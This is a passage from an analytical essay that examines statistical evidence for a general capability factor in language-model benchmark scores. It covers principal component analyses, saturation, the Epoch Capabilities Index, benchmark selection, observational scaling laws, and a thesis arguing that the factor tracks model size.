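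Krakauer tested for a change by adding models one at a time in order of release and recomputing the four-benchmark component at each step. The resulting sequence peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. The test keeps a running total of the deviations from the sequence's average and compares how far it strays with how far it strays when the sequence is shuffled, which gave p = 0.004. But neighbouring values in the sequence come from almost the same set of models, so the sequence would be smooth even if nothing had changed, while the shuffled versions are jagged. The test would often find a change in a running average of coin tosses for the same reason. Krakauer mentions the overlap as a caveat.

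The 64% for the last period can't carry any weight. Four models can fill at most three dimensions, so three components must share all the variance and will average 33% each. The second component in that period explains about 35%. (The paper gives its eigenvalue as 1.88 out of 4, which looks like 47%, but that figure is on a scale that inflates it by a third.)

### Is there a second component?

Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have introduced a second dimension, which separates depth of search from breadth of recall, but says the data cannot confirm this. No second component passed the permutation test in any of the seven analyses.

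In six of the seven cases, the second component couldn't have passed the test. On the five benchmarks, the first component has an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of a total of 5, which leaves 0.50 for the other four components together. The second component needed 1.48 to pass, because the threshold comes from shuffled tables that have no strong first component. The exception was a battery of six benchmarks with nine models, where the second component reached 1.49 but needed 1.92. The failures therefore provide very little evidence about whether a smaller second dimension exists.

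The paper's other evidence for a new dimension is effective dimensionality, which is the squared number of benchmarks divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It equals 1 when one component explains all the variance and the number of benchmarks when all components are equally strong. According to the paper, it rises from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five-benchmark battery as reasoning models arrive. However, the eigenvalues published for all 19 models give a value of 1.2.

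### Narrower ranges and full marks

Even if the share of variance the factor explains really fell from 92% to 77%, the underlying capacity could still be stable. Krakauer interprets Spearman's theory as predicting that this share will stay fixed as performance rises, but range restriction alone can lower it.

If five benchmarks are equally correlated, a general factor that explains 92% of the variance implies a correlation of 0.90 between each pair, and one that explains 77% implies 0.71. General differences between models then have nine times the variance of benchmark-specific differences in the first case (0.90/0.10) and about 2.4 times in the second (0.71/0.29). If the benchmark-specific differences stay the same size, halving the standard deviation of general ability is roughly enough to produce the whole decline from 92% to 77%. Some narrowing is likely, because the earlier period includes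 Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, as well as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Benchmark ceilings shrink the spread of scores further. Suppose general ability produces a standard deviation of 10 points on each of two benchmarks, and everything else, including chance and wrong answer keys, produces 2 points. The correlation between the benchmarks is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96. Once most models are close to full marks, general ability might produce a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the correlation would drop to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, even if the models differed as much as ever in what they can do. The average score on Krakauer's five benchmarks rose from 59% in the earlier period to 80% in the later one, and the curve fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%.

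This loss of spread is called saturation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index of saturation that uses the scores of the top five models and approaches 1 when those scores are statistically indistinguishable near a ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found more saturation, on average, in older ones. If a study follows the same benchmarks for years, we should therefore expect the general factor to weaken towards the end, whatever is happening inside the models.

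A weaker factor also appears without any passage of time. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated effective dimensionality for whole leaderboards and then for the better half of the same models:

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, newer version | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Hugging Face, both versions | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |

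In the first row, these values mean that the first component explains at most 72% of the variance among all models and at most 56% among the better half. The drop from 72% to 56% is about the size of Krakauer's decline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Krakauer, because Wang selected models by their average score, which lowers correlations more than an ordinary narrowing of the range would. Still, to show that models are becoming more specialised, researchers would first have to rule out range restriction, and no one has done so with these data.

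### Did the factor change direction?

Krakauer also measured how far the first component's weights rotate as each new model is added. The cosine of the angle between the old and new weights is found by multiplying them benchmark by benchmark and adding the products. An angle of zero means the weights have not changed.

With four benchmarks in the analysis, no model rotated the component by more than 0.57 degrees. With five, DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees. Krakauer calls this "the Great Rotation" and interprets it as a change in what general intelligence means for these models, as tools take over procedural tasks.

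A six-degree rotation is small. Spread evenly, it would move each of the five weights by about 0.05 from a starting point of about 0.45. Krakauer also dropped each of the 19 models in turn. Dropping DeepSeek V3 rotated the component by 5.6 degrees, dropping GPT-4 by 3.4 and dropping DeepSeek R1 by 3.2. So the rotation mostly shows that DeepSeek V3 has an unusual profile and that 19 models are too few to keep one such model from shifting the component. GPT-4 had the second-largest effect, and it belongs to the period in which all models are supposed to have been improving in step. The tool-based explanation also fits poorly with the benchmarks, which Krakauer says were designed to test models without tools.

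### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer's last test subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a hidden trade-off, in which models of equal general strength gain in one skill at the expense of another.

But subtracting the component produces an average close to this by itself. When the weights are equal, it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its rescaled scores. With *K* benchmarks:

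1. The *K* remainders for each model add up to zero, so their total doesn't vary between models and has a variance of zero.
2. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted twice. If each remainder has variance *v* and the average covariance is *c*, then *Kv* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c* = 0.
3. Therefore *c* = −*v*/(*K* − 1), and dividing by *v* gives an average correlation of −1/(*K* − 1).

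For five benchmarks, the formula gives −0.25. Krakauer's weights run from 0.44 to 0.46, and equal weights would be 0.447, so the formula should be nearly right for these data. Five columns of random numbers would also give −0.25 after each row's average was removed, so the reported −0.24 is no evidence of trade-offs.

Only departures from −0.25 are informative, and some are large. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, which belong to different pairs, correlate at −0.80. MMLU's correlations with the other four benchmarks are −0.40, −0.35, −0.15 and +0.01, which average −0.22. MMLU therefore seems to have no special relation to any of the others, although Krakauer concludes that knowledge trades off against code.

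The two groups seem to be real features of the table. Krakauer calls them reasoning and execution, but they could equally be hard tests and easy tests. GSM8K consists of mathematics problems, yet it pairs with programming and not with MATH, which makes sense if the two tests pair because both are relatively easy.

Difficulty alone can create such groups. Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model score 20, 80 and 90 on each of two easy tests, and 10, 20 and 80 on each of two hard ones. A single ability ranks the models in the same order on all four tests, with no trade-off between them. After subtracting each model's average, the weak and strong models are both 5 points above their averages on the easy tests and 5 below on the hard ones, while the middling model is 30 above and 30 below. The two easy tests now correlate at +1, as do the two hard ones, but every easy test correlates with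 every hard test at −1. The six correlations average −0.33, as the formula requires for four benchmarks.

Krakauer also checked whether the groups persist from one period to the next, reasoning that lasting groups reflect the models' machinery and shifting ones reflect the population. On four benchmarks, four of the six pairwise correlations kept the same sign. All four were negative, as one should expect when the average is forced to be about −0.33. On five benchmarks, the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond held steady, at −0.74 and then −0.77, but the one between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. With seven models in each period, that fall would barely be statistically significant if it were the only pair tested, and it was one of ten. Krakauer concludes that the broad groups come from the transformer architecture and the finer ones from the population. I don't think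 the evidence ties the broad groups to the architecture, because a gap in difficulty between benchmarks would last just as long.

### Newer and larger matrices

Nobody can settle these doubts by adding 2026 models to Krakauer's table. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for MMLU or for MATH-500, a shorter version of MATH. Developers may have dropped these benchmarks because of saturation, cost or marketing. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind *Intelligence Benchmarking*, also now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations.

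Scores on newer benchmarks are still positively correlated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 leading models released between June 2024 and March 2026, and found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and GPQA Diamond. For the nine models that also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the first component explained 82% of the variance in the three benchmarks. These results are useful because the models come from the years when the factor was expected to break up. However, the sample pools 21 months of releases, so part of the 0.72 correlation is due to progress over time.

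Amin also shows saturation in this newer set. The five best models on SWE-bench Verified score within 1.3 points of each other on it, while their GPQA Diamond scores span 9.1 points. With so little spread, the SWE-bench scores of those five models can hardly correlate with their scores on other benchmarks.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* covers 84 mostly recent models and analyzes blocks of its score matrix that have no missing scores. The first component explained 90% of the variance for 42 models on four benchmarks, 78% for 11 models on seven, and 90% for six models on thirteen. The last figure is less informative because six models allow only five components. The paper did not rescale the columns, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more, and the percentages aren't directly comparable with Krakauer's. Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates and found that the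 first component explained only about half the variance in benchmarks created since 2023.

None of these studies repeats Krakauer's comparison between periods. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to having enough models to do so. It includes 757 dated releases, and their estimated capability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date. But different benchmarks cover different models, and the correlations left after removing overall capability are too sparse to analyse for further factors. The paper leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

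### What should happen to the loadings?

Explained variance is a poor guide to whether a capacity is stable. Raw loadings, which measure how many points a benchmark score gains for a given gain in the factor, could be a better one. Ordinary loadings are correlations, so they fall when the models' range of ability narrows. In the table of eight invented models, halving the common shift from 20 points to 10 lowers every ordinary loading from 0.89 to 0.71. The raw loadings stay the same, because each point of general ability still adds a point to every score.

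If models of every generation use one internal capacity in the same way, raw loadings should hold steady across generations, at least on benchmarks far from their floor and ceiling. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and test for it before comparing groups of people. *Position* (2025) argues that it can't be taken for granted between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. A model with extra training on legal questions will do better on the law section of MMLU without becoming more capable in general.

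If the factor only summarises how current models differ, its loadings should change when those differences change. The loadings would stay steady while developers differed mainly in how far they had scaled up, and would shift once some began to concentrate on code. Steady loadings are therefore compatible with both a real capacity and a summary of the population. Shifting loadings would be evidence against a stable capacity, but not decisive evidence, since newer models might keep the capacity and rely on it less for some tasks.

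Krakauer reports component weights rather than raw loadings or correlations. On four benchmarks, the weights stay between 0.48 and 0.52 throughout. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because each step keeps all the earlier models, and any four benchmarks that correlate at around 0.9 will have weights close to 0.5. In other analyses, the weights change more. HumanEval's weight rises to 0.54 among the models of mid-2024, which Krakauer takes as an early sign of code separating from knowledge. It falls to 0.20 in the six-benchmark battery, but that battery uses a different set of benchmarks and only nine models.

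The most direct evidence of drift comes from using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* sorted its 84 models by release date and divided them into thirds. It estimated the relations between benchmarks from either the oldest or the middle third, then used three scores from each model in the newest third to predict that model's other scores. The middle third gave better predictions (p = 0.002). If the relations between benchmarks were fixed, the age of the models used to estimate them should matter little. However, newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones, so the oldest third may have contained less information about the scores to be predicted.

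## Do developers and benchmark choice create the factor?

The correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which skills developers invest in and which tests people choose to include in a battery. Epoch AI has studied both influences using the scores behind its own index of AI progress.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index combines more than 40 benchmarks and gives each model one number, even though no model has taken them all. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current version, which replaced an older one in November 2026. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and the benchmark's slope α:

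expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

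Epoch estimates all three quantities together with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each. The method does not use release dates, developers or training compute. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. When a model has several results on one benchmark, Epoch uses the highest. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

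This procedure would return one number per model even if models had ten unrelated abilities, because the equation allows only one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. So the index is not evidence of a general factor, but a good fit between the equation and the scores would be. Their data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible scores. On average, the equation explained 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to the same scores, with about one adjustable quantity for every five of them.

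### A general component and a Claude component

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI then ran a principal component analysis to see what a single number does not capture. He included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI reported that the first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so no benchmark dominated it.

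The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work on a computer | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Multi-step desktop tasks | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Multi-step desktop tasks | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
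| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict where a pictured ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read this component as skill at long computer tasks combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. When he showed it to a colleague, the colleague said it was just Claude. The five models that scored highest on it were indeed all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", has more to do with who made a model than with how strong it is.

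### What filling the gaps does

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and this one had many gaps. Burnham's two lists of large weights together name 18 benchmarks, so a model with the minimum of eight scores needed estimates for at least ten. He filled the gaps with nearest-neighbour imputation. For each missing score, this method finds the five most similar models with a score on that benchmark and averages their results, giving more weight to the more similar ones. It does this on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

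Averaging smooths away whatever is peculiar to one model, and that tends to strengthen the general component. Suppose a benchmark has a variance of 1 and correlates at 0.6 with general strength:

1. General strength accounts for 0.6², or 0.36, of the variance. The other 0.64 is specific to the benchmark.
2. If the five neighbours are about as strong as the model with the gap, and their specific parts are unrelated, averaging keeps the 0.36 but cuts the 0.64 to a fifth, or 0.128. The estimated scores therefore have a variance of 0.488.
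3. If half the scores are estimates, the benchmark's variance is the average of 1 and 0.488, or 0.744. Its covariance with general strength is still 0.6.
4. The correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.6/√0.744, or 0.70. If 80% of the scores are estimates, it rises to 0.78.

Filling in missing scores could also strengthen the second component. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, its estimated scores will follow the family's profile. Burnham compared the components with those from random tables of the same size, but this doesn't account for the effect unless the random tables had the same gaps and were filled in the same way. However, random tables are too strict a test for a second component, as they were in Krakauer's analysis.

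Cruder ways of filling in missing scores can hide the real pattern. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, a blog post that used Epoch's data on 577 models and 50 benchmarks, first tried replacing missing scores with an average. It reports that the benchmarks then grouped mostly by release date, and so by which models had taken them, instead of by content.

Imputation did not create the general component, though. Epoch AI correlated each pair of 17 benchmarks using only models with real, not imputed, scores on both, and the median correlation was 0.73. If every pair correlated at that level, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, well above the half that Burnham found. The 75% is probably too high, because some of the correlations rest on very few models or on models released years apart.

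### Did the Claude pattern last?

The second component has better support from later data that involve no imputation. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. For each index, Epoch keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

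Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that the advantage in software had lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may have been fading, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index. In September, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software. Astra's mathematics index was a record 170.

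These differences are real but fairly small. The highest general index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, Claude's three-point lead in software equals about eleven weeks of progress, and the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software indexes equals about five months.

### One ability or many budgets?

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes completely different work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

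AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

A score matrix looks much the same in a contingent world as in a deep one. In a contingent world, no skill helps any other. Suppose each benchmark score there rises with the logarithm of what the developer spent on that skill, which equals the logarithm of the total budget plus the logarithm of the skill's share. If budgets typically differ from the average by a factor of about three, and shares by a factor of two, their standard deviations in base-10 logarithms are about 0.5 and 0.3. With many skills, the shares are nearly independent, so the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.74. Ilić and Gignac found about the same correlation, as did Epoch. A deep world with one ability and some benchmark-specific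 variation could give the same figure.

In the deep world as Burnham defines it, developers can improve a model only by raising its one ability, so a company cannot give its models a lasting profile of their own. The Claude component therefore counts against the deep world. Burnham calls it "a bit of evidence" for the contingent one, reasoning that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding (programming in which the model works through many steps by itself) and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

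I think this evidence is even weaker than that, because models could share a powerful general ability and also gain from specialized training. If Anthropic bought more coding data than its rivals, its models would do better at coding than their general ability predicts, and the analysis would produce a large first component followed by a small Claude component. The second component rules out a world with only general ability, which few people believed in anyway, but it does little to decide between the contingent world and this mixed one.

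Claude's later progress in mathematics is just as hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 solved 88% of FrontierMath Tier 4, where Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. (The first version of Tier 4 had errors in 40% of its problems, but even if the Opus score comes from that version, correcting for the errors would raise it to at most about 17%.) Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics, as one would expect in the contingent world, or mathematics may have improved as part of a general improvement. We would need to know what Anthropic trained the model on to tell which.

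Burnham sees stronger evidence for the contingent world in developers' heavy spending on specialized data, such as practice environments for particular industries. This spending would be strange if one ability drove everything. But he notes that developers could be doing this even if practice in one area transfers well to others. Experiments on transfer provide more direct evidence than spending does.

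Statistical models with more dimensions predict scores better. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces Epoch's single capability with four, which its authors call fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. It predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional index. However, its table of scores treats nine levels of human performance as test-takers alongside the AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the reverse pattern, so some of the improvement must come from fitting the humans. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and repeated runs produced different axes until the authors added assumptions about how human groups rank and how model families improve. The legacy axis also consists mainly of older benchmarks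 that nobody has run on the leading models. The four abilities can also correlate with one another, so finding four axes would not rule out a general factor above them.

### How benchmark choice can strengthen the factor

The general factor can look stronger if several benchmarks in a battery measure the same skill. If four benchmarks measure four unrelated skills, the first component explains only 25% of the variance. Adding three near-copies of one benchmark, correlated at 0.9 with it and with each other, raises the first eigenvalue to 1 + 3(0.9), or 3.7, so the first component then explains 3.7/7, or 53%.

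Some of Epoch's benchmarks overlap in this way. At least seven of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on Burnham's first component test mathematics or programming, and FrontierMath appears twice, as Tiers 1–3 and as Tier 4. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight in the index. But overlap cannot explain everything, because benchmarks from different categories also correlate in real data, whereas the copies in the example correlate only with each other.

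Tests with different content can correlate because they share a format. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tested models on the same text puzzles in two formats, once with eight options and once with a blank to fill in. Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by 56% to 54% with options but trailed it by 38.5% to 60.5% without them. If a battery consists mostly of multiple-choice tests, skill at multiple choice will raise a model's scores on all of them and become part of the general factor.

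Selection can also happen when people decide which benchmarks to trust. Ho and colleagues check their index partly by whether it ranks models as users would expect. This is sensible for an index, but if benchmark makers apply the same check, a test that ranks models in an unexpected order will look broken even if it measures a separate ability. Ilić and Gignac similarly dropped single questions that correlated negatively with the rest of their test.

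The effect of benchmark choice could be large. If five of ten candidate benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 on a general factor and the other five have loadings of 0.3, the average correlation among all ten is 0.35. If the field adopts only the first five, the average rises to 0.81, although no model has changed. The extent of this selection is hard to estimate because tests that never caught on have few published scores. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The diversity criterion should weaken the factor, but favoring widely used tests may carry over earlier decisions about which tests looked right.

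This kind of selection exaggerates a general factor that already exists. If all ten candidates had loadings of zero, selecting among them could produce a strong factor only by picking out chance correlations in a small sample of models.

### Training for known tests

Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that the tests and the models shape each other. A developer may train on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or the benchmark's questions may end up in the training data (contamination). Either can raise a score without a matching gain in ability elsewhere.

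Training to the test creates a general factor only if some developers do more of it than others on nearly every test. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and training for a test adds 20 points to the score on it. If half the developers train for both tests and the rest for neither, the variance of each benchmark rises from 100 to 200 and their covariance rises from 0 to 100, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. If half the developers train for the first test and the other half for the second, the covariance is −100 and the correlation is −0.5.

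Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, and that the gap between open and proprietary models may therefore look smaller than it is. If the weaker models get the most test preparation, the measured differences in general strength shrink, and the correlations between benchmarks should fall.

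Private benchmarks offer a partial check on contamination. Five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's current index are private, and they make up 60% of its weight. If the private tests correlate with each other and with the public tests about as strongly as the public tests correlate with each other, leaked questions can't be the main reason for the correlations. But even without seeing the questions, a developer who knows that a private test involves repairing software can train a model on thousands of other software repairs.

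### Trying an unusual test

To get around this problem, Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general component. It should correlate in the deep world, because the ability that helps with everything else should help here too. The correlation should be weak in the contingent world, because no developer has paid to improve that skill.

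He points out two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. And benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention, so the well-known unusual tests may not be typical. A positive result also would not identify an internal capacity, because developers with more money usually train on more varied data, which probably includes more tasks that happen to resemble the new one.

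The nearest thing to such a test so far is NeuroCognition, from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026). The researchers first factor-analyzed Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, with loadings ranging from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. The factor is strong, but the battery is narrow in several of the ways described above. All ten benchmarks came from one company's mainly text-based, English-language collection, and three of them involve programming or using the command line.

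They then adapted three tests that psychologists use with people:

- Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a 3 × 3 grid and supplies the missing cell.
- A spatial working memory test, in which the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without looking again in boxes already ruled out.
- The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker discovers a sorting rule from feedback and adjusts when it changes without warning.

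The tests only partly meet Burnham's conditions. A program generated the text puzzles, the box searches and the card sequences, so models could not have memorized the answers. But psychologists have written about these tests for decades, and the picture version of the matrices uses a public dataset.

Ten models took the new tests. Their average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven ordinary benchmarks, the original ten plus a picture-based one. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the true correlation is very likely positive. The general factor therefore seems to extend beyond the benchmarks that developers usually compete on, which mildly supports the deep view. But the ten models range from GLM-4.5V to Gemini 3 Pro, so differences in developers' budgets could also produce this correlation.

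Scores on the picture version of the matrices, by contrast, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, scored 49% on it, against 28% for GPT-5. This is what we would expect in the contingent world, but it could also come from models misreading the pictures. A model that misreads the picture will fail however well it reasons, and the researchers found that models often described shapes that were not there. Three of the ten models scored between 10% and 13%, about what guessing among eight options would give, so the test could not separate those three.

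The researchers conclude that their tests measure abilities distinct from the general factor. That could be true of the picture matrices, but ten models are too few to show it, since the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from −0.57 to 0.68. They also compared the new tests with a plain average of benchmark scores instead of estimating loadings on the factor. Running the picture matrices on every one of the 156 models that accepts images would be a much better test. If all 156 did and the correlation were still 0.09, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.24.

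## What does the factor predict, and is that evidence of a cause?

A model's scores on a few benchmarks often predict its score on another benchmark well. Good forecasts like these require only that the scores be correlated, whatever the cause. The general factor could therefore predict scores on benchmarks outside the table it was computed from, even if it only summarised that table.

### Forecasting one score from others

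If *k* benchmarks all correlate at *r* with one another and with a further benchmark, their average accounts for *kr*²/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) of the variance in the further benchmark. In the table of eight invented models, where every correlation is 0.8, one benchmark accounts for 64% of the variance in another, and three together account for 74% of the variance in the fourth. A forecast from three scores has a typical error of 11 points, compared with 22 from always guessing the average. The formula doesn't depend on what causes the correlations, so totals of Thomson's dice, which had no general factor, would allow equally accurate forecasts if they correlated at 0.8.

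Real correlations are uneven, so analysts usually start by reducing the known benchmarks to a few components, which lowers the risk of fitting noise compared with using dozens of separate benchmarks. They then find the weighted sum of components that best fits the available scores on the target benchmark. They use the same weights to predict scores for models that don't have one.

### Observational scaling laws

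A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's errors to its training compute. A standard one covers a single family, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, because developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. Most families have only three to five models, too few for a reliable forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled many families by placing a small set of capabilities between compute and scores:

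log(p/(1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Sᵢ = θᵢ log C + νᵢ

Here p is a model's score on the target task, C is its training compute, and the three S values are its positions on the first three principal components of standard benchmark scores. θ and ν differ between model families, while β and α are the same for all of them. Capabilities can therefore rise with compute at different rates in different families, but two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on the target task, even if they come from different families.

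The components came from the scores of 77 models, in 21 families, on eight benchmarks. None of the models had instruction tuning. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

The first equation helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If there is one component, with β = 2 and α = −6, models at S = 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see a jump. Ruan and colleagues examined four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted curves to the scores of weak models and used the curves to predict the scores of strong ones. Curves based on the components gave much better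 predictions than curves based on training compute.

The same method worked for agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. The researchers set aside the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark, GPT-4 on another) and accurately predicted their scores from weaker models. They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, would help stronger models on mathematics problems.

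The best evidence in "Observational Scaling Laws" comes from forecasts fixed in advance. The paper presented its fitted formulas in May 2024, and the researchers then applied them to 20 models released by 1 September, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up, so the pattern was not an accident of the original sample.

However, the forecast of GPT-4's agent score used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. The method relates benchmarks to each other, so forecasting an unreleased model's scores requires a further assumption about how capabilities depend on compute in that model's family. The capabilities are also defined as weighted sums of benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage because it leaves no hidden quantity to estimate. But it makes each capability an index, whether or not a real capacity lies behind it.

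### Is the factor only model size?

Larger models tend to score higher on the general factor, so a forecast based on the factor could work only because the factor tracks size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Ryan Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a proxy for size. Kearns uses the scores of 4,395 models from the newer Hugging Face leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks are all multiple choice and range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64.

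Kearns objects to both existing approaches. Plain factor models ignore size, although it strongly affects scores. Observational scaling laws use principal components, which mix the quirks of each subtask into the capabilities. Kearns's own structured capabilities model has a place for each:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

subtask score = loadings × capabilities + error specific to the subtask

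Each of the five capabilities has its own w, which measures how strongly model size raises that capability. The remainder is the part of a model's capability that size does not predict. Before fitting the equations, Kearns stretches the scores near chance level and near full marks, so that performance can follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises.

In a plain factor model of the unstretched scores, one factor dominated, accounting for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors together. The size of the AI models accounted for 47% of the differences between them on this factor. No factor dominated in the structured model, where the two largest accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as "a proxy for model scale".

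The results don't support a conclusion that strong. When Kearns stretched the scores but left size out, the two largest factors' shares were 41% and 37%, almost the same as with size included, so the stretching must have broken up the dominant factor. The five factors can also correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them. And when Kearns removed each subtask's trend with size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is an important upstream cause, as its steep slope on the general factor in Hardy and colleagues' analysis also suggests, but most of the positive correlation remains without it.

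Including size improved two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but it slightly worsened the fit to the correlations, raising a standard measure of misfit from 0.062 to 0.068. That could happen if size affects some subtasks in ways that don't involve the five capabilities.

Kearns then compared forecasts of the highest 20% of scores on each subtask. To make them, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 subtasks and used the lowest 80% of scores to learn how scores on the held-out subtask depend on those capabilities. The table gives the average squared errors on the stretched scale.

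| Basis of the forecast | Error on the lowest 80% | Error on the highest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling law | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

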